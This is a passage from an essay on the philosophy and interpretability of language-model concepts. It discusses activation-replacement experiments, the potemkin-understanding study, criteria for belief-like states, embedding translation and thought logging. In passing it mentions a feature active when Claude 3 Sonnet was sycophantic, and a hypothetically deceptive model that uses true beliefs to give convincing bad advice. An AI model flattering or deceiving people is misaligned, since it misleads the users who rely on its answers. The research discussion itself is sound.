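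In one experiment, researchers gave a model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried 50 questions of this kind, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The replacement produced the appropriate new answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

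The pattern for "spider" might simply contain some of the pattern for "8". To test this, the researchers replaced the patterns for the answers directly. Replacing the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model's sequence of layers than replacing the answer did, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

They also tested whether one replacement would work across several questions. Exchanging France for China changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent, as expected. But across countries, months, animals and number words, such replacements succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may work with small numbers in some other way, or the method may have found the wrong states for them.

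The clearest evidence that a state can be present without being used comes from experiments with Spanish passages. The pattern for "Spanish" appeared whatever the model had to do with the passage, so a probe would have found it in every case. Replacing it with the pattern for "French" changed which language the model said the passage was in, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

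This is compatible with the state meaning Spanish, since people can also write in their own language without thinking about which language it is. But it means researchers have to say which uses matter for a concept's role. The uses that changed here, reporting and drawing further conclusions, are close to what Harman and Block had in mind.

Another result suggests that probes may mostly pick up activity that has little to do with inference. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a pattern for the unstated middle step by averaging activations, much as one might build a probe. They then split this pattern into a part made up of patterns for words and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the pattern's variance, but replacing it changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, and in only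 6 percent when the researchers kept it from affecting the patterns for the relevant words.

The method mainly finds concepts that a single token can name, so it will miss others. It also misses some information that a model uses. For example, when a model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although the method found no pattern for a number.

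### Defining a concept and applying it

Someone who can say what a haiku is can usually recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models did so correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples, produce new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

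The models failed at about 40 percent of the tasks in both producing and editing. For classification, the reported failure rate is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce words that rhymed, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin" understanding, after the sham villages of the same name.

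They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a few questions will expose it. A few correct sums fit infinitely many functions, which is a version of Kripke's problem, but a teacher can ignore alternatives to addition such as quus because no pupil means them. We can't assume that a model's misunderstandings are as limited as a pupil's.

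A model might misapply a concept because it consistently uses a slightly different one, or because it has no consistent concept at all. To distinguish these cases, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which of the two it had produced. On a scale from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 but applied concepts about as badly as the others, so its mistakes look more like consistent use of a different concept. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

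The study's main weakness is that it has no human scores to compare with the models'. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But a person can explain that a waltz has three beats to the bar and still lose count while dancing. And Harman's novice could copy a good definition of an oak from a book, fail to recognize one in his garden, and still be thinking about oaks. The results show that these models' concepts had poorer or patchier roles than an expert's, but they don't show that the concepts had no content.

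The study also examined only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether the same inner state was responsible for both the definitions and the classifications. Researchers could test this by changing a state that helps produce a model's definition of slant rhyme and checking whether this also changes which pairs of words the model classifies as slant rhymes.

### Four tests for a belief

Researchers can also look for a state that works like acceptance. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state:

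- **Accuracy.** On subjects where we would expect the model to be right, it should mostly mark true sentences as true.
- **Coherence.** It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and reverse when someone adds "not".
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state should mark truth for sentences about cities, numbers and people.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in deciding what to write.

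Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate on their original sentences but not coherent. A state could also be coherent but mark something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, since a model could track truth differently for each subject.

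For a role theorist, coherence and use matter most. One way to test use is to find the activations that seem to mark a sentence as true, replace them with those for falsehood, and see whether the model gets worse at judging the sentence. This test works best when the model has to say whether something is true. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a broader test with an invented example, in which a model knows that umbrellas keep people dry and advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If changing the supposed belief leads the model to recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief.

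But we can't always predict what a belief should lead to. True beliefs can help a model give good advice if it is honest, or bad advice that sounds convincing if it is deceptive. To test for use in general, researchers would need to know what the model is trying to do, which they also hope to learn from its internal states. Existing tests of uniformity are also discouraging. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that models seemed to represent truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities.

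### Matching one model with another

Churchland suggested comparing two people's concepts by pairing them in whatever way preserves the most links. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with *embedding models*, which turn a passage into a single vector. Two models give the same passage completely different vectors, but each places passages with similar meanings close together.

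The researchers gave their program a million vectors from each of two models. The vectors came from different passages, so the program had no examples of a vector and its translation. It learned to translate by meeting three main requirements:

1. As a group, the translated vectors should be indistinguishable from the second model's own vectors.
2. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back should return the original.
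3. Passages that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

To test it, they translated the vector of a new passage and found the closest of 8,192 vectors from the second model. Across 20 pairings of five text-only models, the closest vector belonged to the same passage between 82 and 100 percent of the time. When they dropped either the second or the third requirement for one of these pairings, accuracy fell to zero.

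This partly answers Fodor and Lepore's objection that we can't measure similarity of meaning without first assuming some shared meanings. But training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. On medical records, which were very unlike the training texts, accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 percent depending on the models. It ranged from 0 to 72 percent for pairings with CLIP, the model that learned from both pictures and captions. A later paper, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), has the same aim but uses linear transformations, which are much simpler than the networks Jha and colleagues used.

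Even a perfect match would show only that the vectors are arranged in the same way. The vectors are the models' outputs, and the models don't use them in their internal reasoning, so a match is weaker evidence of a shared conceptual role than the experiment that replaced Texas with California.

A perfect match also wouldn't show that either model's vectors are about anything in the world. A model trained on Earth and one trained on Twin Earth could match perfectly, though their texts were about different liquids. Two models trained only on the same fantasy novels might match just as well, though the places in those novels don't exist. The permutation argument applies too, because if we reinterpret one model's states, we can reinterpret the other's matching states in the same way.

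If two unlabelled maps have the same shape, we can work out which points on them correspond, but not which island they show or whether it exists. If we then learn that one is a map of Crete, the match becomes good evidence that the other is too. Similarly, matching a text-only model with one that has its own connections to the world could help us *find out* what the text-only model's states are about, but the match wouldn't make them about those things.

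### From activations to propositions

A complete list of a model's active concepts would not show how the model combines them or what attitude it takes to the result. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". A model might also represent a war as something that has happened, something to suppose for the sake of argument, or something to bring about. Chalmers therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which means working out a system's attitudes, such as belief and desire, to whole propositions. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of the system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, 80 percent confidence that moving its queen to f8 would win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

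To produce such a log, researchers need a rule for assigning propositions to activations. They can't tell from a list of numbers alone that it stands for a queen on f8, so they need a theory of content. Chalmers says that most such theories rely on *information* (what a state correlates with) or *use* (what it leads to). Probes measure information, and interventions measure use.

What activates a feature and what the feature leads to can point to different contents. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges could activate it too. When they amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. We might say the feature means "the Golden Gate Bridge or a bridge like it" if we go by what activates it, but just "the Golden Gate Bridge" if we go by what it leads to,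 which is the disjunction problem again. Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. But people can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, so the label "sycophancy" may describe the model's behaviour rather than the feature's content.

A log also has to show how concepts combine. Feng and colleagues trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to find which name went with which country. When the model read a short description of an invented world, they could recover from its activations, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But they had to decide in advance which kinds of proposition to look for.

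Experiments that edit whole facts have had mixed results. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed some of the inferences that such a belief should support, but not an obvious one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), also from Anthropic, introduces a method that doesn't need a list of propositions in advance. It uses two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other has to recover the activation from the description. This is closer to the open-ended log that Chalmers wants. But a description can be good enough to recover an activation without giving the activation's content. For example, "the word Texas" might work as well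 as "Texas" if the second model had learned which activation went with that phrase.

Chalmers also discusses Putnam's point that content depends on a thinker's surroundings. We could use facts about the surroundings to help produce the log, or record only narrow content, writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". A log of narrow content would be enough for many predictions, but we couldn't tell from it whether the model's beliefs were true.

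### What a "Texas" feature would have to do

Suppose researchers have labelled a feature "Texas". For it to mean Texas, and not the word "Texas" or "Texas or Oklahoma", it should meet roughly these conditions:

| Condition | What it helps to rule out | Can present methods test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and maps of Texas activate it even when the word is absent | the word "Texas" | yes, by checking what activates it |
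| It does not lead to conclusions about the state when a text is about the rock band Texas | the word "Texas" | yes, by checking what activates it and intervening |
| Activating it leads to Austin, not Oklahoma City | "Texas or Oklahoma" | yes, by replacing another state's features |
| It has suitable effects on many questions and in new combinations | a memorized link between phrases | partly, since many replacements fail |
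| If something about Oklahoma activates it, further information corrects this | "Texas or Oklahoma" | partly, for the cases researchers try |
| The right causal history connects it with Texas | a duplicate of Texas on Twin Earth | not from activations alone |

The Dallas experiment partly meets the first and third conditions. "Texas" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the Texas features led to "Austin". But the prompt mentioned Dallas, which could have helped to select Austin over Oklahoma City. A better test would put the Texas features into the sentence about Oakland, which doesn't mention anywhere in Texas.

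The fifth condition is harder to test because the feature might be active for Oklahoma only in unusual cases, such as a badly scanned map. Researchers could show the model that map, add that the state's capital is Oklahoma City, and see whether the feature becomes inactive. Fodor's proposal suggests another experiment. Researchers could retrain the model so that Oklahoma no longer activates the feature, and check that Texas still does. Then they could retrain the original model so that Texas no longer activates it. If Oklahoma activates the feature only because Texas does, Oklahoma should stop activating it too. This would be easier to try on a model than on a person, but some maps would always remain untested.

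The possibility that the Texas feature is about a word is harder to rule out than the table suggests. Reinterpreting that feature alone would be odd, because words don't have capital cities, but we could reinterpret all the features together. "Dallas" would then stand for the word "Dallas", and "is the capital of" for a relation between the words "Austin" and "Texas". Every replacement would have the same result under either interpretation. Interventions can therefore show how the Texas feature relates to the others, but not that the whole system is about places.

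To decide between these interpretations, we have to look at how the model's states connect with things outside it. For a text-only model, that means tracing its training text back to people who had been to Texas or learned about it from others. A model that can recognize Texas in a satellite image, or use a map to direct a truck to Austin, has some connections to Texas that don't depend on the word "Texas". Researchers can test whether the model uses the same feature for these tasks and for answering the question about Dallas. Whether this shared use is enough to make the feature mean the place depends on which theory of reference is right.
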